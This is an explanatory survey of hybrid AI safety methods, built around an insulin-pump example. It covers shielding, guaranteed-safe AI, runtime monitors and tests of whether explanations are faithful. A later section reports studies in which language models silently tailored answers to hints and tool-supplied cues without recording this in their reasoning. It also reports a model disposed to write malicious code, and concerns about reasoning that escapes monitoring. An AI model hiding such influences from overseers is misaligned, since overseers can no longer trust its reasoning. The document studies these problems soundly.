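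A planner is an explicit program that makes decisions with the help of learned components. The pump's program could consider doses of 0, 0.1, 0.2 units and so on, use a learned model of the user's body to predict the effect of each, and choose the best dose that satisfies the rules. The learned model never issues a dose itself, but if its predictions are wrong, the planner will choose a poor dose even though it follows every rule.

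d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, describe a tension between integrating logic tightly into a network and getting something useful to work. Some logical operations are notoriously hard to implement inside neural networks, and they suggest that leaving these to a separate symbolic program is often more practical. Separation also helps with safety. An engineer can test a dose cap by itself, but she can't easily test a rule whose only trace is a slight change in thousands of trained numbers.

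### Design patterns for hybrid systems

Software engineers use design patterns, which are reusable outlines of solutions to common problems, to avoid designing every system from scratch. *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021) sets out more than fifteen such patterns for hybrid AI. Meyer-Vitali was one of the paper's five authors, and the patterns are the most concrete engineering tool that his later proposal builds on.

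In their diagrams, rectangles stand for data or symbols, hexagons for models and ovals for processes. Every model is either statistical, such as a neural network, or semantic, such as a rulebase or a set of differential equations. "Semantic" here means roughly what Meyer-Vitali later calls "explicit".

Their pattern for informed learning covers the soft constraint above. It reads as follows:

1. Symbols and a semantic model enter an inference process, which produces a conclusion. For the pump, the conclusion might be the highest acceptable dose for each past situation.
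2. That conclusion and the training data both enter the training process.
3. Training produces a statistical model, which then handles new data in the usual way.

Another pattern puts reasoning after learning:

1. Training data enter a training process and produce a statistical model.
2. New data and that model enter an inference process, which produces a symbol, for example "2.0 units".
3. The symbol and a semantic model enter a further inference process, which produces the final result, for example "0.8 units".

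Van Bekkum and colleagues give AlphaGo as an example of reasoning after learning. DeepMind trained a network to evaluate Go positions, and AlphaGo used the evaluations in an explicit search for its next move.

The diagrams show when the semantic model takes part. In informed learning, it does so only during training, so it cannot stop a bad dose when the system is in use, whereas it can when reasoning comes after learning. Just as important, but not visible in the diagrams, is whether the symbolic part can check the network's answer or only justify it. The paper classifies another pattern as a special case of reasoning after learning, although its symbolic part only constructs a justification for an answer the network has already given. This justification, the paper stresses, is unrelated to the network's inner workings. An engineer who looked only at the arrangement of boxes could mistake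 it for a safeguard.

The patterns help people compare systems. For example, they showed that two families of training methods published separately, logic tensor networks and semantic loss functions, have the same design. The paper also applies the patterns to software that matches job seekers with vacancies and to a robot that chooses actions, and reports that the diagrams made the architectures easier to read and discuss. It also claims that the approach can increase trustworthiness, but provides no measurements to support this.

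*Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Actors* (2021) extended the collection to cover people and multiple software agents, which the original patterns left out. *Standardizing Knowledge Engineering Practices with a Reference Architecture* (Allen and Ilievski, 2024) reports that a later survey of published systems found 11 of the original 15 patterns and 33 new ones. Allen and Ilievski object that the patterns are still changing, that only experts can read them easily, and that nothing connects a pattern to the needs it serves. The last objection is the most serious for safety work, because an engineer with the requirement "never below 70" cannot look up which of the 44 patterns would meet it.

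The RAIL principles of August 2026 partly fill this gap. Frank van Harmelen and Annette ten Teije, who co-wrote the 2021 patterns, are among the 17 authors. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, and the principles treat each as a spectrum. The assurance spectrum runs from networks trained without stated requirements, through soft constraints and layers that block forbidden outputs, to networks that meet their requirements by construction. Engineers can use it to ask how strong a guarantee each design offers.

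Chiatti and colleagues find an imbalance in DeepMind's systems. AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs, accepts new lemmas from a user, and the proof checker Lean guarantees that its finished proofs are correct. But AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposed a particular lemma. Similarly, the user of a pump with a strict output check could rely on the limit without knowing why the controller requested 2.0 units. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment is only qualitative, so two engineers could still place the same pump at different points.

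### Shielding

The dose cap limits each dose separately. Shielding extends the idea to sequences of actions. Engineers use a model of the environment to compute which actions are safe in each situation, and the shield blocks the rest. The learned component can still choose among the safe actions.

The model has to list the possible states, the actions available in each, and every state that an action might lead to. The computation then works backwards from danger:

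1. Mark every state that is unsafe in itself, such as glucose below 70.
2. Examine each unmarked state. If every available action could lead to a marked state, mark this state too.
3. Repeat until a full pass marks nothing new.
4. In each state that remains, permit only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

The repetition finds dangerous states that look harmless. A glucose of 100 is normal, but if one unit of insulin is still active and the user eats nothing, the model predicts a fall to 50. Even a dose of zero cannot prevent this, because the earlier insulin keeps lowering glucose. The computation therefore marks the state as unsafe, and the shield blocks earlier doses that would lead to it.

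A shield can also allow for uncertainty. If the engineers accept that a unit of insulin might lower glucose by anything from 50 to 80, they could require that the dose not take a resting user below 110 or an exercising user below 70. The table compares this rule with the original one, and its totals include insulin that is already active.

| Starting glucose | Effect per unit in the model | Total insulin allowed | Result at rest | Result after exercise |
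|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 50 | 1.4 | 110 | 68 |
| 180 | 50 to 80 | 1.375 | 111 | 70 |
| 250 | 50 | 2.8 | 110 | 26 |
| 250 | 50 to 80 | 2.25 | 138 | 70 |

When glucose starts at 180, allowing for possible exercise has almost no downside. At 250, it prevents dangerously low glucose, but a user who doesn't exercise ends up at 138 instead of 110, and years of slightly high glucose also do harm. Allowing for a wider range of effects makes doses safer but less useful. If the engineers allowed for every effect that any human body could show, the shield might permit hardly any insulin.

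Computation also limits how many variables the model can include. With 300 glucose levels and 100 levels of active insulin, there are 30,000 states, which a computer can handle easily. Adding 50 amounts of undigested food and 10 levels of activity raises the total to 15 million, and every further variable multiplies it.

Some language-model systems contain a related mechanism. Chiatti and colleagues describe shield layers that give zero probability to outputs that would break a constraint such as a grammar. Such a layer could guarantee that the pump's meal estimator returns a number of grams between 0 and 150, but not that the number bears any relation to the meal.

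### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out an ambitious plan for building explicit knowledge around AI. It argues that developers of high-risk systems should provide a quantitative safety guarantee, and that testing alone cannot supply one. The plan has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or to bound the probability that it does.

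For the pump, the world model would be the equations for insulin and glucose, and the specification might be a maximum daily probability of dangerously low glucose. The verifier would have to show that the controller and its cap together keep the probability within that limit in every situation the model covers. The controller could remain a black box, because the guarantee can be based on a check of its outputs.

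Much depends on the world model, and the authors rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the program |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test against models made by humans |
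| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that people have formally verified against the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, level 0 because nobody has written the assumptions down and level 5 because the guarantee doesn't need any. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that models engineers make by hand would be on level 4 or 5, which seems too high for the insulin pump's model. Nobody has derived one person's response to insulin from physics, so the pump's equation could reach level 3 at best, after an expert audit.

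One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that we have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology, and that even with such rules, software would struggle to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly calls the biology that some proposals need "wildly past the state of the art".

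Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. One of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe according to the model is safe in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the bound weakens quickly as *n* grows. The pump takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety for a single day is 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 75 per cent. For the bound to support the target of one dangerous low per 100,000 patient-days, ε would have to be about 3.5 in 100 million. The pump might be much safer than the bound suggests, since many model errors do no harm, but evidence of that would have to come from outside the proof.

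They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible, since if a machine can predict the world, someone can model it. But this doesn't show that the kind of model they need is possible. The system's predictions might depend on billions of trained numbers, which would put the model at level 1, where no expert can audit it.

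Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The pump's designers can argue about the figure of 50 because someone wrote it down. This is a good reason to build world models, though it gives less support for calling the result "guaranteed".

Agustin Martinez Suñe defends the approach by pointing out that it does not require a failure rate of zero, because the specification may allow for some probability of harm. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, asks how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would need. Dalrymple and colleagues would let the model include a whole set of possible human behaviours and require safety under all of them. But if the set for the pump includes every injection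 a user might forget to enter, the only safe dose is often zero.

The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, so the system still needs monitoring while it runs. The proposal's example of a self-driving car includes monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and the pump would need them for the same reason. Another commenter on the same post approves of monitoring but misreads the proposal, saying that monitoring would be pointless if a guarantee existed.

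The approach looks most practical where people have built most of the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with tasks such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. They also point out that a whole system can have a clear safety rule even when one of its parts does not. For example, "keep glucose above 70" is easy to write, but no one can formally define a correct carbohydrate estimate for a meal described as "the usual".

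### Noticing that the model no longer fits

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats dependence on models as the central problem in assuring AI. It discusses guards, which are runtime monitors that simulate a proposed action on a model and reject it if the result looks unsafe. Engineers can build a guard by traditional methods and assure it to a high standard, but in a self-driving car the model of the road comes from a perception system that uses machine learning. If that system misses a pedestrian, neither the driving component nor the guard will take the pedestrian into account.

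One remedy is a guard with its own, much simpler model. Automatic emergency braking needs little more than a radar and the physics of a moving car, and engineers can provide strong assurance for it in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it is crude, and may brake unnecessarily or cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest an intermediate safety system that acts earlier and more gently. If the main system identifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the intermediate system could treat it as an unknown obstruction and change lanes.

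The pump's equivalent of emergency braking would be to stop all insulin when glucose falls below, say, 80. This rule doesn't use an estimate of how much a unit of insulin lowers glucose, so cycling cannot make it wrong. But brakes work immediately, while insulin already delivered keeps acting for hours. The pump therefore has to rely on prediction more than the car does, which makes it more important to detect a wrong model.

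Engineers can check some assumptions directly. For example, a pulse sensor could detect exercise, and the software could then switch to a more cautious figure. This works only for assumptions that someone has thought of and that a sensor can check.

They can also compare each input with the training data. One standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is large for unusual combinations of familiar values, such as high glucose with a lot of active insulin. If both inputs are 2 standard deviations above average and are uncorrelated, the distance is √8, or about 2.8. If they normally move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.8, the distance is √40, or about 6.3. A detector with its threshold at 4 would flag only the second case. It would miss the cyclist, because a glucose of 180 with 0.6 units of active insulin is an ordinary combination.

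Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that autonomous systems compare their predictions with what happens next. Small prediction errors suggest that the world is developing as expected, while a large one, which they call a surprise, should prompt the system to process more slowly and carefully or to use a different model.

Suppose a third of the cyclist's 1.4 units acts in each of the next three hours. After one hour the model predicts a glucose of 157, but the true value is 143. If the sensor is often wrong by 15, nobody can tell this difference from noise. After two hours the prediction is 133 and the true value is 105, a gap of 28, so the software can raise an alarm. It is too late to change the dose, but if she notices the alarm, she has about an hour to prevent the low by eating something before her glucose reaches 68.

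*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a learned component report "unknown" or a degraded status whenever its inputs break the stated assumptions or its uncertainty is too high. The explicit part of the system could then avoid treating a doubtful estimate as fact. The paper sets out a research agenda and leaves open how reliably a component can detect when it should report "unknown".

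A detector can miss unfamiliar cases or raise false alarms, and false alarms easily outnumber correct ones when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 20 of the pump's 1,000 doses fall outside its domain, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. At ten doses a day, the user gets about two alarms every three days, and nearly three in four are false, so she may well stop paying attention to them.

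Laboratory results also depend on which unfamiliar cases the testers chose. A detector that reliably recognises exercise may miss a fever. Engineers cannot assume that better models will flag their own likely failures, since the newer agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were not noticeably better at this on open-ended tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby think software that identifies the current driving conditions could be simple enough to assure adequately, but this looks optimistic given Waymo's trouble with construction zones.

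### Gains, costs and the argument from scale

CERTAIN claims that explicit models can guide learning so as to improve generalisation, robustness and interpretability. The evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. Chiatti and colleagues report that hybrids bring "substantial improvements in data efficiency" over purely neural systems, meaning they need fewer examples, but they give no figures and cite three works, from 2018, 2022 and 2024. Van Bekkum and colleagues cite one of the same systems, DeepProbLog, which learned to add handwritten numbers by recognising the digits and then adding them. They call this much more robust than training a network to go straight from images to totals. Adding digits is an ideal case for a hybrid, because the rules of addition are exactly right and never change.

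Tan's 2026 aircraft-wing trial was closer to real engineering, but the generated program passed all the fixed checks, so the trial does not measure how many errors those checks would catch.

The drawbacks of building in explicit knowledge are easier to identify than to measure. Chiatti and colleagues report that proving properties of neural networks often requires simplified assumptions or a lot of computation. A small syntax error can break the connection between a language model and an exact software tool, and choosing the wrong tool early in a task can spoil the later steps. Someone also has to write the knowledge and keep it up to date. For the pump, the main drawback would be the higher glucose that users accept in return for fewer lows. A manufacturer could measure this increase by running the same controller with and without the cap on the same simulated patients, including some who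 exercise, before risking a trial on real patients.

Many machine-learning researchers doubt that any of this effort is worthwhile in the long run. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for this view in 2019. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system, and that this helps for a while, but then a general method with much more computing power overtakes the system. A good deal of historical evidence supports him. The expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on hand-written rules, proved brittle and hard to maintain, as Allen and Ilievski recall. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and in 2017 a successor that used none of them beat it.

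However, the successor kept the rules of Go and an explicit search, and did without only human advice about good moves. AlphaProof goes further in the same direction, combining a powerful learned component with an exact proof checker. Chiatti and colleagues take the progression from AlphaGo to AlphaProof as a sign that stronger assurances need more explicit reasoning. They also cite a 2026 theoretical paper to argue that forgetting and false recall are inevitable in purely neural systems, but one recent result is weak support for a claim about all future AI.

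Scale could well improve the pump's proposals. A network trained on a million users with pulse sensors might learn how exercise changes the effect of insulin far better than an engineer with a single figure of 50, and insisting on her figure would then make the doses worse. Sutton's argument is strong there but weaker for the final limit on the dose, because the engineer needs that limit most when the controller is wrong, and she can't identify those cases from a better average score. More data also helps only if it includes the rare situations that matter. A sensible design might let the network estimate the effect of a unit for each user and moment, but accept only estimates within a range that doctors have approved, and calculate the cap from the highest effect that the evidence does not rule out.

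## Producing explanations and testing whether they are true and useful

Anyone can check the arithmetic of the pump's dose cap, but the learned controller proposes 2.0 units without a readable explanation. Engineers who want an explanation must either build a simpler controller or use a separate method to produce one.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader. Because a plausible explanation can be unfaithful, engineers have to test whether it is true. They have to test separately whether it is useful, since even a faithful explanation can be useless to the people who receive it.

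### Who needs the explanation, and for which decision

A developer who wants to know why the controller overdoses after exercise needs to find the inputs or training records responsible, and may spend a week on it. The user has a few seconds to accept or refuse a dose. A ranking of twenty inputs would not help her, but a note that the dose does not account for this morning's ride might. If a health insurer refuses to fund a pump based on a model's output, an applicant contesting the decision needs to know the grounds for it and what would have changed the result.

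Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, gives the example of an update to an automated insulin delivery system. Clinicians, patients, regulators and the manufacturer's engineers all depend on the update, and he recommends giving each role its own view of it, with stated assumptions, evidence the reader can inspect and a list of what remains unknown. He warns that people may accept a fluent explanation in place of evidence. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly distinguish narratives that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that someone can test. "The dose is high because your glucose is rising" is testable because an engineer can enter a steady glucose, hold everything else fixed and see whether the dose falls.

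### A model simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models people can understand directly instead of explaining black-box models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation cannot match a complex model on every input, because it could then replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its reader cannot tell which ones.

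She also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. A rule of a few lines, based on age, sex and past offences, predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

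The arithmetic behind the dose cap could itself serve as a readable controller for the pump:

dose = (glucose − 110) / 50 − active insulin

A user could check every dose on paper. The manufacturer can measure whether this formula doses worse than the network on the same held-out records, and Rudin is right that developers too often assume the answer.

Her case is weaker for images and text, where the raw inputs are pixels or pieces of words. She has helped develop image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, but nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

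Readable models also help users less than one might expect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for developers and assessors, who have time to study the formula.

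### Scores for each input

If the manufacturer keeps the network, the most common kind of explanation gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are the best-known way to calculate these scores. The calculation starts from a set of reference inputs, called a baseline, and switches them to their actual values one at a time. The change in the output when an input switches can depend on which inputs switched earlier, so each input's score is its average change over every possible order.

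Suppose part of the controller outputs 1 if glucose is rising and the user has logged a meal, and 0 otherwise. Both conditions are now true. The table shows the credit for each condition under two baselines, one with neither a rise nor a logged meal, and one in which users always log their meals.

| Baseline | Order of switching | Credit to the rise | Credit to the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rise, no meal | Rise, then meal | 0 | 1 |
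| No rise, no meal | Meal, then rise | 1 | 0 |
| No rise, meal logged | Rise, then meal | 1 | 0 |
| No rise, meal logged | Meal, then rise | 1 | 0 |

Under the first baseline, each input averages 0.5. Under the second, the rise gets 1 and the meal gets 0. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why the score differs from that of a quiet moment with no food, and the second explains why it differs from that of a moment after a logged meal when glucose is steady. A user who sees "meal: 0" on the display will probably conclude that the controller ignores meals, because nothing tells her which baseline the manufacturer chose.

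Software usually averages over many background records, which makes the choice even harder to notice. If 90 per cent of the background records include a logged meal and, independently, 20 per cent have rising glucose, the rise gets a credit of 0.76 and the meal 0.06. If only half the records include a meal, the rise gets 0.60 and the meal 0.30, which is five times the meal's earlier credit even though the controller hasn't changed.

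*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies a variant called the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index, which can also credit pairs of inputs, to a real insulin-dosing network for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Under the first baseline above, the index would credit the whole 1 to the pair and nothing to either input alone, which better describes a rule that needs both. Under the second baseline, it would again credit only the rise, so the explanation still depends on a hidden choice of baseline.

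Calculating the scores exactly means considering every combination of inputs, over a million for just twenty, so He and colleagues estimated them from a sample by regression. They also added penalties for scores that contradict medical knowledge, and revised the penalties with a panel of three specialists. In a separate evaluation, the overlap between the factors that experts considered most important and the method's top ten rose from 58.6 to 80.6 per cent.

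The penalties changed only the explanation, not the network that chose the doses. In one case, a patient had received less insulin before lunch on the previous day, and his glucose after lunch had then risen. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the new dose. The doctors considered that wrong, and a new penalty changed the explanation to show the combination raising the dose. If the original score was a sampling error, the penalty may have corrected it. But if the network was lowering the dose for that reason, the original explanation had exposed a dangerous fault and the new one concealed it. Doctors' agreement with the new explanation doesn't show which of these happened. He and colleagues also shuffled inputs to see which ones the network relied on, and found a generally similar pattern, but an average across patients is weak evidence about a single dose.

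LIME, another popular method, creates many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The explanation depends on a hidden choice of how far the copies may differ from the original case. For example, an insulin controller might give nothing below a glucose of 110 mg/dL and (glucose − 110) / 50 units above it. For a user at 120 mg/dL, copies spread evenly from 115 to 125 produce a formula that adds 0.2 units for every extra 10 mg/dL. Copies spread evenly from 70 to 170 include many values where the controller gives nothing, so the formula adds only 0.13 units.

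### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. This suits someone contesting an outcome. In an invented example, the insurer's model doubles the number of daily glucose checks, adds the years since diagnosis, and approves applicants who score at least 10. An applicant with three daily checks and three years since diagnosis scores 9. She would have been approved with four daily checks, or with one more year since diagnosis.

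She can make only the first change, so the insurer would have to select explanations that people can act on. But this selection can mislead, because a model may have many counterfactuals and the insurer might present the least embarrassing one. The explanation also describes only what would change the model's output. Checking glucose more often might get her the pump without improving her health, and predicting the effect on her health would require a causal model.

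People seem to like counterfactual explanations. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images. In the study they considered most rigorous, 118 participants received either counterfactuals or one of two kinds of input score. Counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, although the participants were not medical experts.

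### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

One way to test an explanation is to replace the model's trained numbers with random ones. If the explanation reflects what the network has learned, it should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues did this to image classifiers, layer by layer, and examined heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture mattered. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map after the numbers were randomized. These maps mostly showed the edges in the picture, and people had found them convincing because objects have edges. Grad-CAM, which became the most common method in the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, passed this test.

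Passing the test shows only that a method's explanations depend on the model's trained parameters. A method that turned those parameters into meaningless noise would also pass, because different parameters would produce different noise.

A second test is to delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, for example by replacing them with average values, and check that the output changes more than when other inputs are deleted at random. The results can mislead when inputs work together. In the example with the rise and the meal, deleting either one takes the score from 1 to 0, so each appears to account for the whole score. If either fact were enough alone, deleting one would change nothing, and both would appear irrelevant. Engineers therefore have to delete groups of inputs as well. Deletion can also create cases that never occur, such as a large dose an hour ago with no insulin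 active now, and the network may respond oddly only because the case is unrealistic.

The third test, planting a known cause, comes closest to giving the engineer a correct answer to check explanations against. She could add a clinic code to the training records, raise every dose from one clinic by a unit, and train a test version of the controller on the result. She would then change only the code to confirm that the dose changes. A faithful explanation method should rank the clinic code near the top for patients from that clinic. The test shows whether the method can find a cause this crude, but it may still miss subtler ones.

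### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The network can also arrive at an answer by computations that it never writes down, so this plain-language text may not fully explain the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. When the hint changes the answer to C, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

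In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Rates also varied by kind of hint, and were only 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5 per cent for those that appealed to consistency.

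These percentages depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points. A ten-point gap between two studies that used different classifiers may therefore come only from the classifiers. The wide range among his 12 models is harder to attribute to the choice of classifier.

Hints in the user's message may also be the easy case. Agents read emails, files and search results, which can influence them just as much. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as whether a county should resettle refugees. They put identical cues about the user's political or ethical leanings either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned. Some cues stated the preference outright,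 and others left the model to infer it from raw emails or browsing history. Another language model then judged whether the answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool or when they had to infer the preference. To measure the practical effect, Gema and colleagues multiply the share of answers that follow the preference by the share of those with no record of the decision. If half the answers followed the preference and the reasoning recorded the decision in 60 per cent of those, 20 per cent of all answers would follow the preference with no record of the decision. This figure was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for tool cues than for cues in the user's message, depending on the model.

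Instructions did not reliably help. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed largely because silent tailoring to cues in the user's message increased, which is not a real improvement.

Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, also tried to pick out the tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored response, it would rank the pair correctly 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer added one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, but gave no detectable benefit when the cue came from a tool. The experiment tested opinions rather than dangerous actions, and the two models that judged the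 transcripts sometimes disagreed. Still, the result is a bad sign for plans to supervise agents by reading their reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests do not distinguish a false account from an incomplete one. Any short text must omit most of what happens in a network. They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test in three small models with three dots. In many of their settings, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed, so the reasoning had some influence on the answers even though it never mentioned the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a related test, inserting errors into the reasoning to see whether later steps depend on them, and concludes that the text's influence varies with task difficulty.

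Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question. In one model, the probability that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint about a professor reached nearly 90 per cent, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. But if each response has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is already about 89 per cent (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a supervisor normally reads only one response. Extra responses made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks.

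Their distinction is sound, and it matters to a developer, who can learn a lot from an incomplete account. Such an account is less useful to someone deciding whether to override a system, because the influence it omits may be the one that should have changed her mind. If the reasoning behind a meal estimate mentions a guess about portion size, she has a reason to check it, but she learns very little from reasoning that mentions nothing suspicious.

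Developers have become more cautious as well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, reports that the model's written reasoning is less dependable for monitoring than its predecessor's. The company still wants to preserve this kind of monitoring but says auditors also need other methods. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside safety researchers worried about Astra's design, mainly because other companies might copy and extend it until models did most of their reasoning without writing it down. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

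### Looking inside the network

If the text is incomplete, researchers can examine the network's internal activity. At each step of its computation, a language model holds a long list of numbers that later layers use and modify. Researchers try to work out what information these numbers carry, then alter them to see whether the output changes. Altering the numbers is essential because a network may carry information that it never uses.

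Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate how a small change in a model's internal numbers would affect the words it produces, now or later in the text, and average this effect over a thousand prompts. The lens can then be applied to the model's internal numbers at a particular moment to produce a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it ever does.

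When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it output only the count, but the lens also found "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In a model they knew was disposed to write malicious code, the lens found "secretly" and "trick", so it passed a version of the planted-cause test. Suppressing the activity that the lens detects left the model fluent but hampered its more complex reasoning, which is good evidence that the network uses that activity.

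Gurnee and colleagues think the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. In its basic form, it can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the network. Someone still has to interpret a list such as "secretly, trick", and an auditor who finds nothing alarming cannot conclude that nothing alarming is there. For now, only developers with access to the model's internals can use the lens. It would not work on the pump's controller, which has no vocabulary. The pump's engineers could instead look for an internal signal that tracks active insulin, alter it, and check that the dose responds.

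### Whether explanations improve decisions

A faithful explanation may still not help anyone. To test whether it helps, researchers have to compare people who receive AI advice with an explanation against people who receive the same advice without one. If they compared the first group with people who had no AI, they could not separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the advice.

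He and colleagues made the right comparison, with doctors setting insulin doses. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* did the same with dermatologists, and one of the better studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review did so with neurosurgeons reading brain scans.

| Study | Participants | AI advice alone | With explanation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
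| Brain scans, reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues | 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% correct | 88.5% correct | No |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI* | 76 dermatologists | 79.9% balanced accuracy | 82.7% balanced accuracy | Yes |
| He and colleagues | 8 clinicians | Average error 1.01 units | Average error 0.89 units | No |

The melanoma study is the best evidence here that explanations can help, though the effect was small and uneven. In that study, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

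In the insulin study by He and colleagues, confidence rose more clearly than accuracy. On a ten-point scale, it went from 7.18 without AI to 7.79 with the AI's dose alone and 8.49 with the explanation. The senior clinicians became more confident even though their accuracy barely changed. All eight saw the same 40 cases in each condition, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers measured error against doses recommended by an expert panel, so the study doesn't show whether patients' glucose levels would have been better. They also tested ten cases with deliberately faulty explanations. The benefit shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors, who had gained most from the genuine explanations.

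*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that explanations raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy, which had already risen to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer. The experimenters had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so most would have done better by accepting all its answers. The study's test statistics imply that it had only about 27 participants.

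Explanations also do not reliably protect people from bad advice. In an experiment from *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, 328 students screened job applicants with no advice, AI advice, or AI advice and a visual explanation. The explanation was meant to help them spot incorrect advice, but it did not offset the harm caused by that advice.

Across the 51 imaging studies, the results look much better for trust than for safety. Of 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found an increase. Of 34 that measured decisions, 23 found an improvement. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeons as a positive example, but nearly all of the neurosurgeons' gain came from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians accepting wrong predictions, and two of these had good results. In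 one of the others, clinicians accepted 86 per cent of the predictions that researchers had chosen because they were wrong. The median study had only ten clinicians. In the only real-time trial in an actual workflow, 45 emergency doctors did not change their diagnoses.

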